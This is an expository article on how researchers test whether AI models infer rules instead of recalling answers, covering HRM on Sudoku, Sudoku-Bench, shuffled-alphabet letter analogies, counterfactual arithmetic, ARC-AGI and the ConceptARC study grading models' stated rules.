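Suppose a solver that can use the constraints fails on 45% of hard puzzles and 1% of grids with one blank, while a solver that cannot use them fails on 100% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the one-blank grids. Then a failure on a hard puzzle multiplies the odds that the solver can use the constraints by 45/100, or 0.45, and a failure on a one-blank grid multiplies them by 1/25, or 0.04.

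However, a nearly complete grid is also unfamiliar to HRM. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026) report in a Japanese conference paper, *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, that Sudoku-Extreme puzzles have about 56 blanks on average. They tested HRM on 100 handmade puzzles from the Japanese publisher Nikoli that have as many blanks but need much less search. HRM solved 98 of them, compared with 55.08% of Sudoku-Extreme in the same study. They checked for overlap with the training data only by comparing the grids as strings, which would miss disguised copies. But their version of HRM had trained on only 1,000 puzzles, so such copies are unlikely to explain the score.

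HRM can therefore solve easy puzzles if they resemble those in its training set. A person who knows the rules can fill in the last cell without practice. HRM's need for similar examples suggests that it learned a way of turning sparse grids into full ones, and that what it learned about the constraints was specific to that process.

Ren and Liu's remedy supports this explanation. They added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on simple grids disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. HRM's internal states also began to follow almost the same path on different grids with the same row missing, as expected if HRM had started processing those grids in the same way.

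The symmetries that can leak answers can also help test whether a solver has found the rule. Relabelling a puzzle doesn't change the problem, so one might expect such a solver to do equally well on every version. HRM did not, even though it had been trained partly on relabelled puzzles. When Ren and Liu gave it nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs in which it settled on an answer, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training copies and votes from ten snapshots of the network raised it to 96.9%.

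Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. On a typical hard puzzle, its error stays flat for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. Sometimes it gets stuck on a wrong grid. They argue that extra attempts would help a careful reasoner much less than they help HRM.

But ordinary Sudoku search also involves guessing. A program that applies the constraints perfectly, tries low digits first and stops after a fixed time would also solve some relabelled versions of a puzzle and not others. So the gain from relabelling is evidence that HRM's search is unreliable, but much weaker evidence about whether it has learned the constraints. In one case that Ren and Liu examined, the wrong grid that attracted HRM had fewer repeated digits than the grids around it, so the network seems to have been sensitive to the constraints even though it broke them. The grids with one blank cell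 are better evidence against HRM, because completing them requires no search.

### Puzzles with their own rules

HRM cannot take a new rule as input, so it needs new training if, for example, two cells that may normally match have to differ. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) tests language models on puzzles whose constraints change from one to the next. Of its 100 puzzles, 80 are variants and 20 are ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli. In a variant, digits might have to increase along a line or add up to the number in a circle. Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, chose such puzzles because a solver has to understand the rules before it can choose a method.

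One 6 × 6 puzzle has blue lines that cross several regions, and the digits on a line must have the same sum in each region it crosses. One line covers two cells in one region and four in another. Two different digits from 1 to 6 add up to at most 11, and four different digits to at least 10, so the sum must be 10 or 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro found this, narrowed the possibilities further and solved the puzzle. It failed on a harder 9 × 9 variant because it used trial and error and missed the key deduction, which an expert reached in about four and a half minutes.

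Varying the rules makes it hard to succeed by recalling old solutions, but the prompt states every rule, so this is still a test of deduction. An induction test could use the same puzzles but replace the text of the extra rule with several solved grids. To check whether a solver had found the rule, the test could include a puzzle with several solutions under ordinary Sudoku rules but only one under the hidden rule. A solver that had missed the rule would probably choose a wrong solution.

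Models were not allowed to run code in the original tests, because a standard constraint-solving program can handle many of the variants. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that two of the best models each solved in a single response.

| Grid size | Number of puzzles | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 15 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| 6 × 6 | 15 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 70 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
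| All | 100 | 14.0% | 11.0% |

In most failures, the model confidently gave a wrong solution. Some models responded that information was missing, which Seely and colleagues link to variants often starting with few or no digits. An ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku needs at least 17 starting digits, so a model familiar with ordinary puzzles might treat an empty grid as a mistake.

Scores have risen since. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, OpenAI's GPT-5 led on the 9 × 9 puzzles in March 2026 with 25.7%, in a format where the model fills in the grid over several turns. Much stronger models have come out since, so this probably understates what current models can do. It is also unclear how much of the score came from puzzles with unfamiliar rules. If the test used the original set, 25.7% is 18 of the 70 puzzles, and 20 of those 70 are ordinary Sudokus.

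## Letter-string analogies with a changed alphabet

Testers can also alter a familiar puzzle so that remembered answers become wrong. In one case, they shuffled the alphabet used in a set of letter-string analogy problems. Language models did much worse, but people did not. Researchers disagree about whether the models missed the rule or worked it out but could not find the right letter.

### If abc becomes abd

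If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed problems like this in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy. Most people answer ijl, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But the example also fits "replace the last letter with d", which gives ijd, and "replace every c with d", which leaves ijk unchanged. Researchers count ijl as correct only because people tend to agree on it.

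In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. The problems involved six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first letter with its predecessor, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter, and sorting. In harder versions, the question also looked different from the example, for instance by using numbers or doubled letters. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

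GPT-3's training data may have included similar problems, since a number of web pages discuss letter-string analogies. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, point out that Webb et al. had told reviewers this. Even without such problems, the data would have contained the alphabet many times, so a model could continue i, j, k from memory.

### One problem in two alphabets

Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet and put the new order in the prompt. The new order, in groups of five, is xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e. The table shows one problem in both the usual and the shuffled alphabet. The example uses the sixth to ninth letters of each alphabet, and the question uses the 21st to 24th.

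| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | f g h i → f g h j | b f z t → b f z n |
| Question | u v w x → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Answer using the next letter in the alphabet provided | u v w y | p d i s |
| Answer using the next letter in the ordinary alphabet | u v w y | p d i d |
| Answer copying the example's new letter | u v w j | p d i n |

The shuffled version is diagnostic because a solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet answers p d i d instead of p d i s.

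Hodel and West also tested problems that skip a letter, so that x y l k becomes x y l b. On these, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It still did well at deleting a repeated letter, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet. The 121 students who took the test did about as well as on the original problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols in a fixed order, and tested about 260 people and three models. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% over all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most with symbols. On the hardest problems, people scored 26.0% and the best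 model 19.5%. These scores leave little room for a further drop, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the alphabet.

Moving only a few letters also leaves some items that don't test whether the solver used the changed alphabet. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompts, b and u are swapped and the question is what i j k l becomes, but the answer is i j k m in either alphabet.

### Was it the counting?

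In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered problems require a solver to convert letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting. If so, the low scores were false fails. They tested GPT-4 on Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet with and without letting it write and run code. It did significantly worse than people without code, but about as well as them when it could use code. Roughly 100 people took each version of the test.

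The errors they list imply the following scores for GPT-4 with code, out of ten problems of each kind.

| Kind of change | Adjacent letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Delete a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct a wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
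| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

Of the 50 errors, 23 followed another rule that fitted the example. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting gives j r q a h, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example and gives h a q r j. A solver that makes this kind of error has found a rule, though not the intended one. Such errors also accounted for 39% of the wrong answers that Lewis and Mitchell sampled from their human participants.

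GPT-4 used code to look up positions without being told to, and it explained its correct answers accurately. Both suggest that it understood what the new order was for. It probably wasn't recalling published answers, because it did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet.

However, GPT-4 could also reason in words before answering when it had code, whereas without code it had to give only the answer. The reasoning may have helped on its own. The code also put the problem in a familiar form by replacing each letter with its position in the changed alphabet. Python counts from zero, so b f z t → b f z n becomes 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, which a model could solve even if it can continue only familiar sequences.

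Counting is also hard to separate from rule-finding. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine of ten problems wrong because it assumed, without running code to check, that the new letter immediately followed the last. Webb and colleagues call this a difficulty with counting, but the step size is part of the rule, so GPT-4 also failed to find the rule.

Lewis and Mitchell object that the problems don't require counting. To get from c to s in the shuffled alphabet, a solver only has to see that s comes next, and doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter. They had asked the models for the letter after or before a given one. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 gave the correct next letter 100% of the time and the correct previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3 gave the correct next letter 82% of the time.

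### Stating the rule as a control

The comparison suggested for RELIC's grammars would also be the best way to settle this dispute. The model would get the same problems twice, once with only the example and once with the rule stated, such as "replace the last letter with the one two places later in this alphabet". The answer format and the amount of reasoning allowed would be the same both times, and the model could not run code either time.

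| Model's difficulty | Example only | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot find the rule | Low score | High score |
| Finds the rule but cannot locate the letter | Low score | Low score |

Lewis and Mitchell's next-letter questions come close to this control. GPT-4 answered them almost perfectly, so difficulty locating letters is unlikely to explain its failures on single-step problems. It could still explain failures on problems that skip a letter, because none of the questions required finding a letter two places away. Each question also required only one letter, whereas the analogies require a whole string.

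Scoring each letter separately would also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) did this with small open models and the ordinary alphabet, on problems such as b c d → a c d. In its tests, a Gemma model given two examples got the unchanged third letter right every time but the new first letter only 23.6% of the time. This narrows down the failure to the letter the model had to change. It also suggests that the model could identify which part to copy, although a model that copies by default would get the third letter right too.

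Researchers can also look for a rule inside a model. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) builds on the discovery of components that replace particular symbols with abstract roles, identify the pattern among the roles, and turn the result back into symbols. Transformers trained from scratch on abstract sequences developed similar components, and more varied training data made these components stronger. Such a mechanism could handle any alphabet, but its presence does not show that GPT-3 or GPT-4 used it on the shuffled alphabet.

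Poor counting is a less plausible explanation for recent models' failures. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no errors either way. Failures on the analogies today probably have another cause, although counting letters is not quite the same as finding a place in a shuffled list.

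### Familiar tasks with changed rules

The idea of checking whether a model has understood a changed alphabet came from *Reasoning or Reciting?*, in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They told the models what had changed, so the tests measure how well a model applies a rule, not whether it can find one. Each task had a simpler question to check that the model had understood the change. For addition in base 9, the question was which number comes next. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when it could reason step by step.

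| Task and change | Usual rules | Changed rules | Simple check under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set of three cards, with the rule for one attribute inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

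GPT-4 could identify where the chess pieces started but could barely use that information, since guessing would score 50% on the task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. They concede that the changed tasks may be inherently harder. For example, sums in base 9 tend to have more digits.

Including worked examples in the prompt closed part of the gap in addition. With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. In the more familiar base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. The prompt stated the base even without examples, so many of the original errors were failures to carry out the procedure. An induction test would wrongly count such errors as failures to find the rule.

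*MatheMagic* includes the control missing from the letter-string dispute. It applies nine changes to ordinary arithmetic, such as reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to every result. A model sees examples with or without the rule stated.

| Model | 512 examples | 512 examples and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 76.9% |

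GPT-4o-mini failed 52.8% of the problems when it was not given the rule and 23.1% when it was. If it would also have failed that 23.1% without the rule, about 44% of its failures on the induction test came from difficulty in applying the rule. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 28%. All three models were therefore worse at finding the rule than their scores with the rule would suggest, but a large minority of their wrong answers are weak evidence about their ability to do induction.

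Some right answers are also little evidence of whether a model used the rule or a memorised pattern. One of the changes swaps two digits in the question and then swaps them back in the result. With 1 and 2 swapped, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping back gives 133, the ordinary answer. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to roughly 20% of the questions. If the models got all of those right, GPT-4o-mini solved only about 34% of the remaining questions and GPT-5 about 84%.

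With few examples, Qwen2.5 72B often gave the answer that would be correct in the ordinary alphabet. With more examples, it did so less often but made more errors of other kinds, which suggests that it had detected a change without identifying exactly what it was. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, and more than one rule may fit even a long list of examples.

### Rules for invented languages

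In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models and asked them to write or translate in those languages. The prompts stated the rules and gave no examples of the output, so this too tests whether models can apply rules. The researchers wanted to find out whether models can follow instructions that go against the usual patterns of words and letters.

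One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might repeat these just because they appear in the prompt, so the researchers compared three prompts. When the prompt did not mention the pairs, GPT-4o's median story contained none. When the prompt listed the pairs with an instruction to write ordinary English, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs. When it presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language, they made up 56.6%. The instruction therefore had a much larger effect than listing the pairs.

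The translation tasks were stricter because they had answer keys. One task combined about 17 requirements and replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen came closest when allowed to reason first, with a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether known text could have supplied the answers. They searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about zero marking a space or the end of a word, and its few matches came from unrelated contexts. They then used a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from what usually follows the preceding tokens in those collections. Given 12 versions of the translation prompts, it predicted a token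 from the correct answer only once, and in the wrong place.

The second check shows that a solver relying only on common sequences in those collections would have failed, so the close translations must have come from something else. The search is weaker evidence because it covers only public collections, and the training data of GPT-4o and Qwen are private. It would also miss text that describes similar rules in different words.

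## ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ConceptARC: grid puzzles with a new rule each time

Shuffling the alphabet makes remembered answers wrong, but a solver that has seen other letter-string problems can still look for the same kinds of change. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles in which every puzzle has a different rule. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. The best AI systems now solve about nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Researchers have used ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format, to find out which rules solvers used to reach correct answers.

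### One rule and a few demonstrations

Each task has at least two demonstrations, typically three, that pair an input grid with an output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see coloured squares, while language models usually get digits from 0 to 9. The task below is invented and much smaller than most. Each digit is one cell, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

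| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 030 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 030 |
| Demonstration 2 | 000 / 500 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 500 |
| Test | 002 / 000 / 400 | ? |

Demonstration 1 fits both "coloured cells fall to the bottom" and "turn the grid upside down". Demonstration 2 rules out the second rule, because turning the grid upside down would leave the 5 in the middle row. So the coloured cells fall, and the answer is 000 / 000 / 402. The demonstrations don't show whether two coloured cells in the same column would pile up or one would replace the other, so a fair test grid avoids that case.

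An output counts only if every cell is right, though ARC allows two attempts. Even a 3 × 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so blind guessing almost never works. ARC also has no answer choices, which in RAVEN could leak the answer. Guessing is more likely to work when the output is very small or when the demonstrations make only a few outputs plausible.

The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. Chollet and colleagues assume only core knowledge, a psychological term for ideas that children typically acquire before age four, such as what an object is, when shapes touch or enclose each other, and how to count. Because a few examples fit many rules, ARC makes the intended rule a simple combination of these ideas. However, a language model that reads the grids as digits may find other rules just as simple.

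Chollet and colleagues do not publish the tasks they use for official scores. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models and 120 fully private tasks for the final competition scores. The semi-private tasks have passed through AI companies' servers, so they could have leaked.

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the final set contains only tasks that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve every task, but not that a typical person would score 100%. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger and others cite an average human score of 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, which is somewhat easier than the private one.

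### From 24% to 91%

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, holds a yearly competition. The 2024 winner solved about 54% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a semi-private set at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort one.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. The best entry in the 2025 competition, by the team NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task, and 54% at $31 a task with extra software that made it check and revise its answers. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

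ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the target for the grand prize. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already said that this would be the benchmark's last year in an official contest. (ARC-AGI-3, which has a contest of its own, replaces the static puzzles with games.)

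Since the private tasks are unpublished and the winning system ran offline, it is very unlikely to have looked up or memorised the answers.

### Overfitting to a hidden test

A private test set keeps a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. The public and private tasks draw on the same ideas, such as objects falling, patterns repeating and shapes enclosing one another. Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set also appears in its training set. Developers can make more puzzles from these ideas, and NVARC's 2025 entry relied heavily on such synthetic data. For a model trained this way, many private tasks will be new combinations of familiar ideas.

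The model still has to work out the combination from the demonstrations, so a correct grid may be a genuine pass for that puzzle. But the score is weaker evidence that the model could find an unfamiliar kind of rule. The same doubt arose when Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on MuSR problems.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. A score at that level therefore does not require broad knowledge. The same network solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, even though the two benchmarks share a format and assume the same core knowledge.

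CompressARC, a network built by Liao and Gu with only 76,000 weights, is a useful comparison because it starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Its training objective is based on description length. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Training on other puzzles cannot have contributed to those scores, although Liao and Gu knew what ARC puzzles look like when they designed the network.

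Chollet and colleagues think that large language models now overfit to ARC's format, though they cannot tell whether developers do this on purpose. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would both match only one time in 90, so Gemini 3 was almost certainly trained on material about ARC. Knowing the colour names does not solve a puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this familiarity raises scores.

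Beger and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to measuring it. They replaced the digits with symbols (! for 0, ? for 1, & for 2 and so on) and tested GPT-5.2 twice with each version. The puzzles stay the same, because the digits were only labels for colours. Unlike a shuffled alphabet, the symbols do not give the solver a new order to learn.

| Public evaluation set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
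|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Scores fell by an average of 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, a third of the original ARC-AGI-2 score. A solver that treated the digits as arbitrary labels should have lost no points. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted models such as GPT-5.2 to the digits.

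But symbols might also be harder for a model that had never seen ARC. Language models read text in chunks, which may join neighbouring punctuation marks, and a 0 suggests an empty cell, unlike an exclamation mark. A useful control would be to shuffle the ten digits among the colours, which would break ARC's colour code but keep the familiar characters. Another would be to replace digits with symbols in grid puzzles unlike ARC's, where the drop should be smaller if training on ARC is the cause. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of ARC-AGI-1 with symbols, so most of its successes did not depend on the digits.

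### ConceptARC and the stated rule

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Performance can overstate competence (a false pass) or understate it (a false fail). ARC's official scores measure only performance, so Beger and colleagues also asked models to state the rule.

Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023. ConceptARC covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids for each puzzle. That makes 480 tasks, all meant to be fairly easy for people. Each model had one attempt per task and had to return an output grid and a rule in words. The researchers also had grids and rules that people had produced in the 2023 study.

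They graded a rule as correct-intended if it captured the designers' concept, correct-unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. In one task, each input grid contains several objects, and the output is the same grid with the top and bottom objects removed. The table paraphrases four of the rules.

| Solver | Stated rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|
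| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

In the demonstrations, the top and bottom objects also happened to come first in Gemini's order. Gemini's output for the test grid was wrong, which exposed the shortcut. A person looking at coloured squares could not have used Gemini's rule, because the colours have no numbers in the picture. o3 could have ruled out its answer by checking it against all the demonstrations.

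In another task, the input is a single row and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The rule produced the right grid. The invented rows below show how that can happen.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4 6 4 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 5 7 | 5 | 5 |
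| 5 1 7 | 1 | 5 |

Only the last row is a diagnostic item, because Claude would always falsely pass a test made of rows like the other two.

### Right grids and wrong rules

When the models read the grids as digits and could run Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. People, who saw pictures, got 73%. The next table gives o3's results with Python, for both digits and pictures, as numbers of tasks calculated from the published percentages.

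| o3's stated rule | Digits, right grid | Digits, wrong grid | Pictures, right grid | Pictures, wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 264 | 11 | 98 | 94 |
| Correct-unintended | 76 | 61 | 27 | 62 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 15 | 156 |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 28 |

When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 got 363 grids right but gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 99 of them, or about 27%. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. o3 slightly outscored people on the grids but captured the designers' concept less often.

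When the puzzles were given as pictures, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule, instead of overstating it. o3 stated the rule on 192 tasks, or 40.0%, but got only 29.2% of the grids right. The gap of about 11 points understates how often o3 stated the rule but got the grid wrong. This happened on 94 tasks, partly offset in the totals by 42 tasks where o3 got the grid right without stating the intended rule. Many of the failures came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong. The researchers found visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. Without Python, which gave it access to image-processing software, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right.

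We can use these counts to work out how strongly a single grid indicates whether o3 found the intended rule. With digits, o3 produced the right grid on 96% of the tasks where it stated the intended rule and on 49% of those where it stated another rule. A right grid therefore only doubles the odds that o3 had the intended rule, while a wrong grid divides them by about 13. With pictures, the two percentages are 51% and 16%, so a right grid triples the odds. A wrong grid lowers them by only about 40%, which makes it weak evidence that o3 missed the rule.

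The grades also help explain why some concepts were harder than others. On counting tasks, where the output is often tiny, o3 got 80% right with digits and people got 61%. On tasks about cleaning up a noisy pattern, where the solver has to reproduce most of the grid, o3 got 46.7% and people got 89%. Beger and colleagues suggest that models have trouble producing complicated grids, but o3's stated rules suggest that it failed to find the intended rule. It got 16 of the 30 clean-up grids wrong, yet across all 480 tasks it combined the intended rule with a wrong grid only 11 times. Across the three models, about half of the clean-up rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended.

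Some correct grids were marked wrong because of their formatting. Claude's score with digits and without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with extra brackets around the rows.

### How reliable are the grades?

The grades depend on human judgement. When four graders independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Careless errors would affect people's rules and models' rules alike, but bias might affect one group more than the other. Graders could often have guessed whether a person or a model wrote a rule, because people mentioned buttons in the test software and models mentioned rows and index numbers.

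The human data also have gaps. The 2023 study collected no rules for wrong grids, and about 19% of the rules for right grids were missing or too unclear to grade. Leaving these out of the total raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who drew the right grid may not have bothered to describe the rule properly. But the true difference between people and o3 could still be well below 20 points.

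People saw pictures, but the models scored best when given digits, and nobody has tested people on digits. People might also use numerical shortcuts if they saw numbers. The digits are probably not the whole explanation, though, because when o3 saw pictures, 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules. That comparison is also imperfect, since o3 could use Python to convert the pictures to numbers and had to answer in digits.

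The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule given with it, and for o3 with digits it did 98% of the time. This check is least useful when the grid is right but the stated rule is unintended, because the intended rule leads to the same grid and the grid can't show which rule the model used.

One run is weak evidence of whether a model can find a particular concept. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 tasks, and although the overall percentages hardly changed, only about 55% of the tasks got the same grade all three times. o3 could often find the intended rule but did not do so reliably. Across four settings with digits, it stated the rule at least once on 86% of the tasks, compared with 57% in the single setting in the table.

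Newer models have replaced all three models in the study. They score far higher on ARC-AGI-2, but o3 also scored high even though many of its rules were unintended. Beger and colleagues knew of no earlier work that graded models' rules on the original ARC tasks, so it is unclear how often today's best systems use the intended rules.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Beger and colleagues describe the unintended rules as different from what the designers had in mind, not as wrong. One can defend them more strongly, because they fit every demonstration, which is all the evidence the solver has. The study used slight variations on ARC's standard prompt, which does not mention colours, so a model has no obvious reason to ignore the order of the digits. A person given tables of numbers might reasonably look for numerical patterns too.

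Some of the unintended rules may be the intended rule in different words. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is close to a definition of being outside. If a rule like this gives the right output for every possible grid, the model has found the generating rule, and a lower grade reflects only how much its wording differs from a person's description.

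But many of the other unintended rules are worse by ordinary standards. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, which takes fewer words to state than o3's rule of sorting shapes by size and breaking ties by colour number. In another, the intended output was one copy of a repeating pattern, but o3 described a five-step procedure for trimming rows and finding the shortest repeating block. The unintended rules also predicted less well. When the grids were given as digits, o3's unintended rules gave the correct next grid on 76 of 137 tasks (55%), compared with 96% for its intended rules. Such a rule may have been a reasonable choice given the demonstrations, but it was still a wrong guess about how the designers had made the puzzle.

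In the remaining 76 cases, an unintended rule produced the right grid. Each ConceptARC puzzle has three test grids, so one could check whether the stated rule also works on the other two. This would catch some shortcuts but not all. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells, and it gives the right answer on all three of the puzzle's test grids.

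A grid designed to test Claude's rule would show that it can fail. Suppose a plus sign of 5 cells lies on top of a 4 × 4 square. The plus sign fills 5 of the 9 cells in the rectangle around it, a density of 0.56. 11 of the square's 16 cells remain visible, a density of 0.69. Claude's rule would therefore choose the plus sign, although the square is underneath.

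## Requiring the rule itself in a form a machine can check

In the ConceptARC study, people had to read and judge each stated rule. If the solver instead submits its rule as a formula or a program, software can run it on every example and on as many new cases as the tester likes. Running the rule also avoids penalising unusual wording. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, …, for which (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) are both correct. A grader that compared the text of the formulas would mark one wrong, even though they give the same number for every n.

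Chen and colleagues propose scoring a rule by the share of examples it reproduces. But a rule can reproduce all of them and still be a list of special cases. A tester can catch such lists by trying the rule on new cases or penalising its length.

### Labelled objects in small worlds

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires the solver to state the rule in a form a machine can check. Each problem shows several small worlds, each with 5 to 12 objects. Objects may have two properties (P and Q), and two kinds of arrow (R and S) may run between them. Some objects carry a label. The solver has to write one formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. The formula is in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". It cannot name individual objects, so the solver cannot just list the labelled ones.

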